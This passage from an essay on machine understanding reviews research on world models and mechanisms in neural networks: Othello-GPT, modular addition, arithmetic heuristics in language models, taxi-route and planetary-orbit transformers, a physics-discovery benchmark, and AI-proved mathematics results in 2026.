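| Flip a disc (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc on a board no legal game could reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible boards provide the strongest evidence. No sequence of moves leads to them, so a network that relied on which moves usually follow which would have no basis for its predictions. Othello-GPT still predicted the right moves almost every time.

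A probe can also read information from a layer where the network doesn't use it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) describes a single-layer network that played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read most of the board from the network's activations, but changing this internal board didn't change its moves in the expected way, apparently because the change came after the only layer that could have used it. In an eight-layer network, changes to the middle layers did work, but changes to the last two had no effect, although the probe was close to its most accurate there. By the last layers, the network has probably already used the board to choose a move.

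Even if an intervention shows that the network uses its internal board, the network may also use other methods. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a cruder rule might work there. Changing the internal board still changed the moves in late positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both methods at once.

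The cruder method may make Othello-GPT less reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves. It was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. The original error rate of 0.01% did not reflect this weakness because it counted only the network's top choice.

### Many local rules

A person would follow a game of Othello by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a network would need about as many layers as there are moves to do this. An eight-layer network therefore can't do it for a 60-move game and has to compute who owns each disc another way.

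OthelloGPT seems to work out much of its internal board using rules that each cover a small part of it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that other researchers had identified in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, because the move may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. When it is wrong, later neurons have to correct it. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern one row down. The 2024 researchers' best guess was that the whole network is a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact method.

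To find out how common these rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a line that makes a move legal, such as an empty square followed by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own.

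The researchers then switched off the neurons for one line at a time. Excluding squares near the centre, the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when the same move was legal because of a different line. So the neurons do what their trees describe, but the move usually kept much of its probability, which suggests that other parts of the network also support it. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, a mechanism that tracks flips across the whole board rather than using local rules.

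These results are compatible with the finding that Othello-GPT has an internal board, though the two are sometimes presented as conflicting. Local rules can compute the state of the board, and more local rules can compute the legal moves from it. Using many rules doesn't make the result shallow, either. If we count every starting square, direction and length, there are only 960 lines that can make a move legal. A network that detected all of them correctly would apply the rule for legal moves perfectly. But it would not know, as a beginner does, that this is one rule that would work just as well on a ten-by-ten board.

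Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether the original result was specific to one network. They trained seven language models of different designs, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on the same kinds of games. With the full set of random games, every model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3% to 6%. A simple linear mapping could also closely align one model's internal activity with another's. This similarity makes a fluke unlikely. However, models that had all learned the same statistics about moves might also align, so it is weaker evidence of an internal board than the interventions are.

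### Addition on a clock

Unlike Othello-GPT, which learned many rules tied to particular squares, another small network learned a single method that covers its whole domain. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, Neel Nanda and different colleagues trained it on addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. The network got nearly all new sums right only after about 10,000 passes through its training examples, long after it had memorised them, a delay known as grokking.

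When the researchers examined the network's internal computations, they found that it turned numbers into angles. A clock, which adds modulo 12, shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. Because a full turn leads back to the start, this gives the right remainder without any division.

The network calculates the combined angle with the standard formula

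$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and the matching one for sines. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score for how close it lies to that angle. With numbers $a$ and $b$ and modulus $P$, the score is roughly

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{P}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where each $k$ stands for a circle that turns $k$ times as fast as the clock. One circle would give the right answer, but only narrowly, because neighbouring numbers score almost as well. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, adding a circle that turns five times as fast separates them:

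| Possible answer | Ordinary circle | Circle five times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The network that learned to add modulo 113 represents numbers as angles on five circles and adds them by rotation. This procedure covers all 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, including those that were not in its training data.

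To see when the method appeared, the researchers switched off either the parts of the network that carried it out or everything else, at many points in training. The method formed gradually while scores on new sums were still low, so for a while the network had a general method that wasn't visible in those scores. The scores rose sharply later, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

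This is one of the clearest known cases of a network replacing memorization with a rule, but the network was tiny and did only this task. Beckmann and Queloz also report that it learned the general method only when the researchers used the penalty.

### How language models subtract

Large language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four of them, including two versions of Llama 3, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer immediately, without written working. The researchers found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the models' correct answers.

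Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even or when there is a certain remainder. Each slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern or passes information to later neurons. In a simplified version, one group might favour results from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those ending in 8, so only 158 would fit all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could match 91% of the important neurons to such patterns.

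They tested the account by switching off all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy, which started at 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern and by less on other problems. When they switched off the 25 neurons per layer that best matched each problem, one of the models got almost nothing right. The models' ordinary mistakes happened because the neurons gave the correct answer slightly too little support. Missing patterns weren't the cause, since problems the models got wrong had more matching neurons than problems they got right.

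Unlike the cue words that BERT relied on, these patterns are relevant to the right answer. The last digits of 226 and 68 determine that the answer ends in 8, whereas the word "not" has no bearing on whether an argument is good. An answer's rough size and last digits can be enough to identify it. The clock network also combines several imprecise answers into one precise one, but its circles all follow from one rule and work equally well for every sum. The language models' patterns apply unevenly, so some problems get too little support.

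The patterns are at least not tied to one way of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one form but not another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers.

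That figure is less surprising than it looks, because the copied activity comes from layers where a probe can already read the answer. The researchers may mostly have been copying the answer into the failed run. Still, the result suggests that a model can fail a word problem even when it can do the arithmetic, perhaps because the right numbers didn't reach the neurons that could have processed them.

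These findings apply to models that store each number up to about 1,000 as a single token, so they don't process its digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. A reasoning model can also write out a sum column by column, which would be a third method.

### Concepts, facts and principles in one network

Beckmann and Queloz use cases like these to distinguish three kinds of understanding. The most basic is conceptual understanding, which means connecting different appearances of the same thing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, has a pattern of activity that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the pattern affects the model's output.

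Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts, which can be fixed, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, or changeable, such as who owns a square in Othello. Principled understanding, the highest tier, means having a rule that ties many facts together, as the clock network does. Beckmann and Queloz call this network's understanding "crystallized" because its method is fixed once training ends. They contrast it with the ability to work out a new principle on the spot, which they think language models are weaker at.

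A network that reaches a higher tier still uses mechanisms from the lower ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from reciting text and using shallow cues to applying general methods. In one experiment they discuss, researchers removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it could still largely reason logically.

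The mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Other researchers found a part of a language model that correctly processes an argument's logical form, but the output also depends on parts that respond to whether the content is plausible, and these can outweigh the logical part. This could help explain why models, like people, judge arguments partly by how believable they are.

Beckmann and Queloz are right that success on ordinary tests, even broad success, can't reveal whether a model relies on unifying principles or many heuristics. But their conclusion is too strong as a claim about all tests. For example, a test that varies how believable an argument is while keeping its logic the same can show that believability interferes with a model's reasoning, without anyone examining the model's internals. Internal evidence is most useful when nobody has thought of the right variation to try,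 or when the methods a model might be using would give the same answer on every case a test could include.

### Does having a board amount to understanding the game?

Someone could accept that Othello-GPT has an internal board and still deny that it understands anything. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate models. A climate model may have no variable for the jet stream, but an expert can find a jet stream in its simulated winds. We still wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams.

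They give three reasons for treating Othello-GPT differently. Simple probes can read the board from its activations, the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together in a layout resembling the real board, and changing the encoded board changes the moves it predicts. The layout is the weakest reason, since Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of it even in an untrained network. The changes in predicted moves are strong evidence that the encoded board is not just an artifact of the probe. But they don't really distinguish Othello-GPT from the climate model, because changing the simulated winds would change the forecast too.

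The climate comparison is more persuasive if understanding requires consciousness, or something else that both systems may lack. If understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a domain depend on one another, we have to specify the domain and the dependences. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) picks out the sequence of board positions, the rule that updates them and the limits on legal moves. Othello-GPT does well by that standard, since it predicts the right legal moves even for boards that could never arise. There is no comparable evidence that it grasps why one legal move is better than another, and predicting the random moves it was trained on didn't require this.

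Li and colleagues also trained a version on real championship games, which were played to win. By changing its internal representation of individual squares, they found that its predictions often depended on squares that didn't affect whether a move was legal, as we'd expect if it had learned some strategy. But it had far fewer games to learn from, its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misread more than 9% of its squares. Cao and colleagues, citing later tests of a network trained on such games, warn that a model can choose legal moves, and probes can read the board from its internal state, even when it is probably relying on memorised statistics about its training games.

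## Does a model that predicts well carry its knowledge to new tasks?

A program can name a legal move in more than 99% of positions while keeping no record of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, and they play on until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room. Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows, and a program ignores everything that has happened and picks a column at random. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so it is full in only one of 1,001 cases. The share of states in which no column is full is therefore

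$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7\approx0.993$$

Every move is legal in all of those states, so the program can't make an illegal one. Yet it couldn't tell an empty grid from one with a single space left in each column.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that is always right about the next legal move must also be right about every longer sequence. Being almost always right guarantees much less, because two states can allow the same next moves but different later ones. Suppose column 3 has room for two more discs on one Connect Four board and for five on another. Both boards allow a disc there now, and the difference shows only after two more discs have been played in that column.

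They therefore propose two measures that look further ahead. The compression measure takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction measure takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are legal in one state but not in the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the model assigns each step a probability above a small threshold, such as 1%. The random Connect-4 program scores perfectly on compression because it treats all sequences alike, but it misses every difference between states.

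### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers, the design behind most language models, trained on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. Each training example gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east", and the networks learned to predict the next turn. One network was trained only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks.

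By ordinary tests all three had learned the city. Their next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and probes could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The other measures, and a test in which the researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with a random legal one, gave a different picture:

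| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (share of real differences found) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Routes in the first training set average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of rides would have no detour ($0.99^{40}\approx0.67$). With a success rate of 69%, the network seems to have failed nearly every time it was pushed off its route. It had never seen a taxi off the shortest route in training, which helps to explain the failure, but anyone who knew the streets could have planned a new route from the next corner.

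Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when no real street fitted a turn. The map for the random-walk network included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. So the network's mistakes were not just random, and the researchers concluded that it was far from recovering the street map.

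### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. They found a separate direction in its activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. To check whether the network used them, they replaced the taxi's encoded position with another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection instead.

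The network also encodes many of the streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and supplied a legal move, the activity for the correct next intersection rose most in 76.6% of cases. A probe that predicted the next intersection from the current activity was right 89.2% of the time. The researchers call the map "highly faithful", which describes the intersections better than the streets, but these results are hard to reconcile with the tangled map drawn from the network's routes.

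Beckmann and colleagues explain the difference by showing that the network sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. The signal for the true position is usually the strongest, but it weakens when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. Such situations make up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the mapping test.

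To check this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. That supports the explanation, though more than a quarter of the detoured rides still failed. The compression score also rose, from 0.52 to 0.69. Vafa and colleagues had taken a low score as a sign that a network doesn't recognise when two routes reach the same place. But the network had encoded the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including the 94 that failed the compression test because the continuations were long and difficult.

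The defence doesn't apply to the network trained on shortest routes. Only 12.7% of its intersections could be identified reliably, and a probe for its streets was right 23.5% of the time. That network seems to have learned routes without learning the map. The random-walk network has learned most of a map but can't always use it. If understanding requires correct use in new cases, the random-walk network only partly understands the city.

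### Learning a new task from a few examples

Detours test how a model does its original task in unfamiliar conditions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a model carries over when it learns a different task. They used the idea of inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when a few examples fit many rules. Someone who understands chess and sees a few positions labelled "good for White" will generalise from the pieces and threats, not from irrelevant details such as the colour of the paper.

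Their test repeatedly fine-tunes a model, meaning that it trains the finished network a little further, on small sets of examples with made-up labels. Each label depends only on the underlying state. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label the model predicts for $x$ after fine-tuning on the set $D$. When there are two labels, the scores are

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

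$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

where the probabilities are averages over many sets and pairs of sequences. The first score shows whether the model respects state, by giving the same label to sequences that end in the same state. The second shows whether it distinguishes states. A model that labelled everything alike would do perfectly on the first and get zero on the second. Different states often share a label by chance, so the researchers rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 no better than guessing.

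In the simplest case, a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so a model that bases its labels on position should label them alike. A transformer that always predicted a legal next move scored only 0.48 for treating sequences with the same end position alike and 0.68 for telling apart sequences with different end positions. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

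In Othello, a transformer trained on game records scored 0.70 and 0.62. One that had never seen a game scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so training on the game had not made the network more likely to generalise by board. Vafa and colleagues then looked for what it was using instead by separating pairs of boards that allow the same legal moves from pairs that don't. The trained transformer scored 0.46 for telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When they fine-tuned models to write out the whole board, the wrong boards often had exactly the right set of legal moves, so the models had often recovered only enough of the board to list those moves.

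This is consistent with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves. When a network learns a new task from 100 examples, it can encode the whole board and still rely on legal moves, because its training made them most important. The taxi network shows that the two can coexist. It groups intersections with the same legal moves close together, and Beckmann and colleagues found that this makes its errors less harmful, since a turn that is legal at the intersection it confuses with the real one is often legal at the real one too.

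Training on Othello also helped more than those two scores show. A transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time when its new task was to say whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The figures were 96.5% and 85.5% when the task was to say which half of the board held more black discs. So a good deal of knowledge about the board transferred to ordinary questions about it. The made-up labels are a harder test because one board's label is unrelated to another's, so a model can succeed only by treating different sequences of moves that lead to the same board as equivalent.

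### Planets without gravity

The best-known part of the 2025 study concerns planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict their positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force, and his law also applied to problems that Kepler's laws did not cover. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same advance.

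They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, or adjustable weights, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given a series of positions, it predicted the next ones almost perfectly on new systems, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The predictions were poor even for our own solar system. After fine-tuning it on thousands more systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on the network's force predictions for five samples of solar systems, and it found five different laws. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't contain the distance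 at all.

The network was not necessarily applying the odd formulas, such as the cosine law. A formula search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are bad, it fits their errors. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that was given the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law for all five samples. The search therefore failed to find the law from the network's predictions because those predictions were too inaccurate.

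### Two replies

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bins and made each bin a separate token. Tokens start with random codes, so at first the codes for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Its codes predicted the true coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that doesn't represent distances accurately is unlikely to learn a force that depends on them.

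Using fewer bins helps, as does giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers. With plain numbers, however, small errors build up until a predicted planet falls into its sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a little noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. The new networks predicted simplified orbits well. Given 100 past positions, they modeled orbits somewhat as Kepler did, by the shape of the ellipse. Probes could recover the ellipse's dimensions from these networks almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) but the force less well (about 0.9).

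To get something like Newton, the researchers let the network see only the last two positions. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last step. Gravity changes that step through the acceleration $\mathbf a_t$, which is proportional to the force. With only two positions, the network can't fit an ellipse directly, so it needs something equivalent to the force to predict the next position, and probes could now read it with an $R^2$ of 0.999.

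The reply shows that a transformer can avoid the original failure, but not that the new network has Newton's law in a form it could use elsewhere. The evidence comes from probes, and a network that predicts the next position from the last two has already nearly computed the force. The task was also easier, because every star pulled equally strongly. In the original data the stars' masses varied tenfold, and a network restricted to two positions couldn't have predicted those orbits accurately, because two positions aren't enough to determine a star's mass.

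Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the test instead. They repeated the orbit experiment, froze the trained network and fitted a linear probe for the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe given only raw positions. After the fine-tuning that Vafa and colleagues had used, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuned network still encoded mass but had partly lost its encoding of speed and distance. Internò and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples were too narrow, since every star in them had the same mass, and that the fine-tuning overwrote knowledge it was supposed to reveal.

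This is a good reason not to infer from a failed transfer test that a network never had the relevant information. The probe's readings were off by about 25% on average, though, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the network encoded locations only roughly. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know what the network would use when it learned something new, which a probe doesn't show. In this case, the network discarded the distance. Someone who plans to fine-tune such a network needs to know that, even if another method could have preserved more.

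### What accurate prediction rewards

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the network that fitted ellipses predicted further ahead more accurately than the one that computed forces, because it used 100 positions rather than two, which averaged out small errors. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. These orbits really are ellipses, so fitting them isn't a shortcut like using the word "not" in BERT's test. But the ellipse doesn't apply to a planet pulled by two stars, whereas someone with Newton's law could add the two forces together. The researchers got a network to compute forces by limiting it to two positions, which they knew suited that method.

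A more general remedy is to change what the network has to predict. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can look back at the whole sequence at every step, so nothing forces it to keep a compact summary of the current state. Their method also trains the network to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next token. On the random taxi routes, this raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the success rate with frequent detours from 85% to 95%.

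Training a network to predict several turns ahead also gave 95% on detours, but left compression at 0.64. A third method scored 0.32 on compression and still managed 87% on detours, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the compression score. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns ahead does improve compression, so the effect may depend on the details. Even ordinary prediction did better in Teoh and colleagues' study than in the 2024 study, where compression was 0.50 and detour success 74%. Teoh and colleagues made six passes through the training data instead of one, so some of the original weakness probably came from stopping early. Prediction can teach a network a good deal about a city, given varied routes and enough training, but it doesn't guarantee a usable map.

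### General models in unfamiliar worlds

The taxi and orbit networks were trained only on routes and positions. A large language model has also been trained on physics textbooks, so it needs separate tests. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them but labelled only "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. With one planet and one star the masses are constant, so a model that applied the inverse-square law could have calculated every value from a single example. The failure is therefore informative, but the test covered only five solar systems, and writing out hundreds of small numbers is laborious even for someone who has found the law.

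A larger and more recent test, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), uses 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as gravity that fades unusually fast, invisible particles, or a force that periodically reverses. The model chooses where to release test particles, sees how they move, and can revise its ideas over several rounds. It then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. To pass, it must predict new trajectories to within a set margin and score at least 0.9 out of 1 on its explanation, which another language model grades against a rubric written by people.

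Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds with one attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% with one and 36% with five. A model that only recited Newton's law would fail in these worlds, and half of them are unpublished, so passing is much better evidence of transferable knowledge than accurately predicting ordinary orbits. The gap between one attempt and five suggests that these models could often find the right idea, but not reliably.

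GPT-5.5 had smaller prediction errors than Claude but passed fewer worlds. Their average explanation scores were close, at 0.59 and 0.61, so the averages alone are weak evidence of any difference in understanding. The trend over time is more informative, because with more than four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving while its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers, whereas Claude kept revising the law itself.

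Both models did worst in worlds with something hidden, such as an extra dimension or several kinds of particle. Wiemann and colleagues say most failures came from too little experimenting. In one case, a model didn't measure at enough different times to notice that the force was changing. A physicist might miss that too. The study has no human scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the models had trouble with the physics or with deciding what to measure.

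## Do solved research problems and written reasoning show that a model understands?

No model can have read the answers to the unpublished worlds in DiscoverPhysics. Unsolved mathematics problems share this advantage as tests, because their answers are unknown when the model is tested. AI systems solved a great many of them in 2026.

In May, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt. The problem asks for the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart among $n$ points in a plane. Paul Erdős had conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than $n$, and the model disproved this. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counts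 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

One of the October papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter for this have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes below $x$ and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of that number, the result means that, roughly,

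$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\lesssim x^{7/8}$$

For primes below $10^{16}$, this allows an error of around $10^{14}$. The full hypothesis replaces 7/8 with 1/2, which cuts the error to around $10^{8}$. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models.

### What a new proof rules out

A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. It also can't have relied on a cue like the word "not" in BERT's test, where the task was to choose the right one of two given statements. A cue might help a model guess whether a conjecture is true, but the model would still have to write the proof.

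Many of the October proofs also come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. In November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported that about 45% of the papers had such code. The one obvious place for a shortcut in a Lean proof is the formal statement of the theorem, because a hard conjecture carelessly translated into code might become easy to prove. The statement for the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard mathematical library, so there is little room for such a mistake.

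By the likelihood argument, these results should be strong evidence against memorised answers and simple cues as explanations, and a sceptic who relied on those explanations should change their mind. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss each thing AI has done and name something it hasn't done yet as the real test. The complaint is fair against anyone who said that a solved Millennium Problem would persuade them, but less fair against someone who had a different explanation in mind all along, such as search.

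A program could propose arguments almost at random, keep whatever passed a check, and eventually prove something without grasping any of it. The October results leave little room for a blind search of this kind. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt. If a 20-page proof takes about 20,000 tokens to write, 20 million tokens would cover a thousand complete drafts. Nobody would hit on a correct 20-page proof in a thousand blind tries, so the model must already have been good at telling promising steps from hopeless ones. (The zeta result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much more computing.)

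The model made no progress on about 3,600 problems, but this is weak evidence against understanding because the mathematicians who understood those problems best hadn't solved them either.

### Are the successes mostly counterexamples?

Search would be a better explanation if the models were mainly finding counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, and a program can sometimes find one by generating candidates and testing them one by one. This explanation seemed plausible in August, when the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers observed that models had solved almost all of their most famous problems, including the unit distance problem, by finding counterexamples.

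Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, also warned that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, he showed that there is a number $N$ beyond which no exceptions occur, which refutes the claim that exceptions occur beyond every number. $N$ is technically a counterexample to that claim, but mathematicians call the result a theorem because all the work went into showing that an arbitrary large odd number is a sum of three primes.

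The later results don't fit the August pattern. Leech and colleagues class only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, as counterexamples. In December, djbinder counted solutions to the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Drawing Gowers's distinction differently would change these shares somewhat, but only a very unusual version of it would make most of AI's successes look like lucky finds.

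### Recombining known methods

The models build on existing methods, sometimes very recognisably. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat close up) with a related object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding this trick, and two recent papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The zeta paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

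Recombination is a good objection to the claim that the models invent ideas from nothing, but a much weaker one to the claim that they understand the ideas they use. Elgin and de Regt associate understanding with applying ideas to new cases, and using Sauer's trick on two unrelated problems looks like an example of this. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and remarked that mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

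Some of the proofs also depart from the route people expected. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in integers. The corresponding question about fractions stayed open because nobody could find the right kind of formula to pick out the integers among the fractions. The model's 62-page proof does not use such a formula and relies on two other new results from the same release. A system that could only imitate the usual approach would presumably have got stuck where people did.

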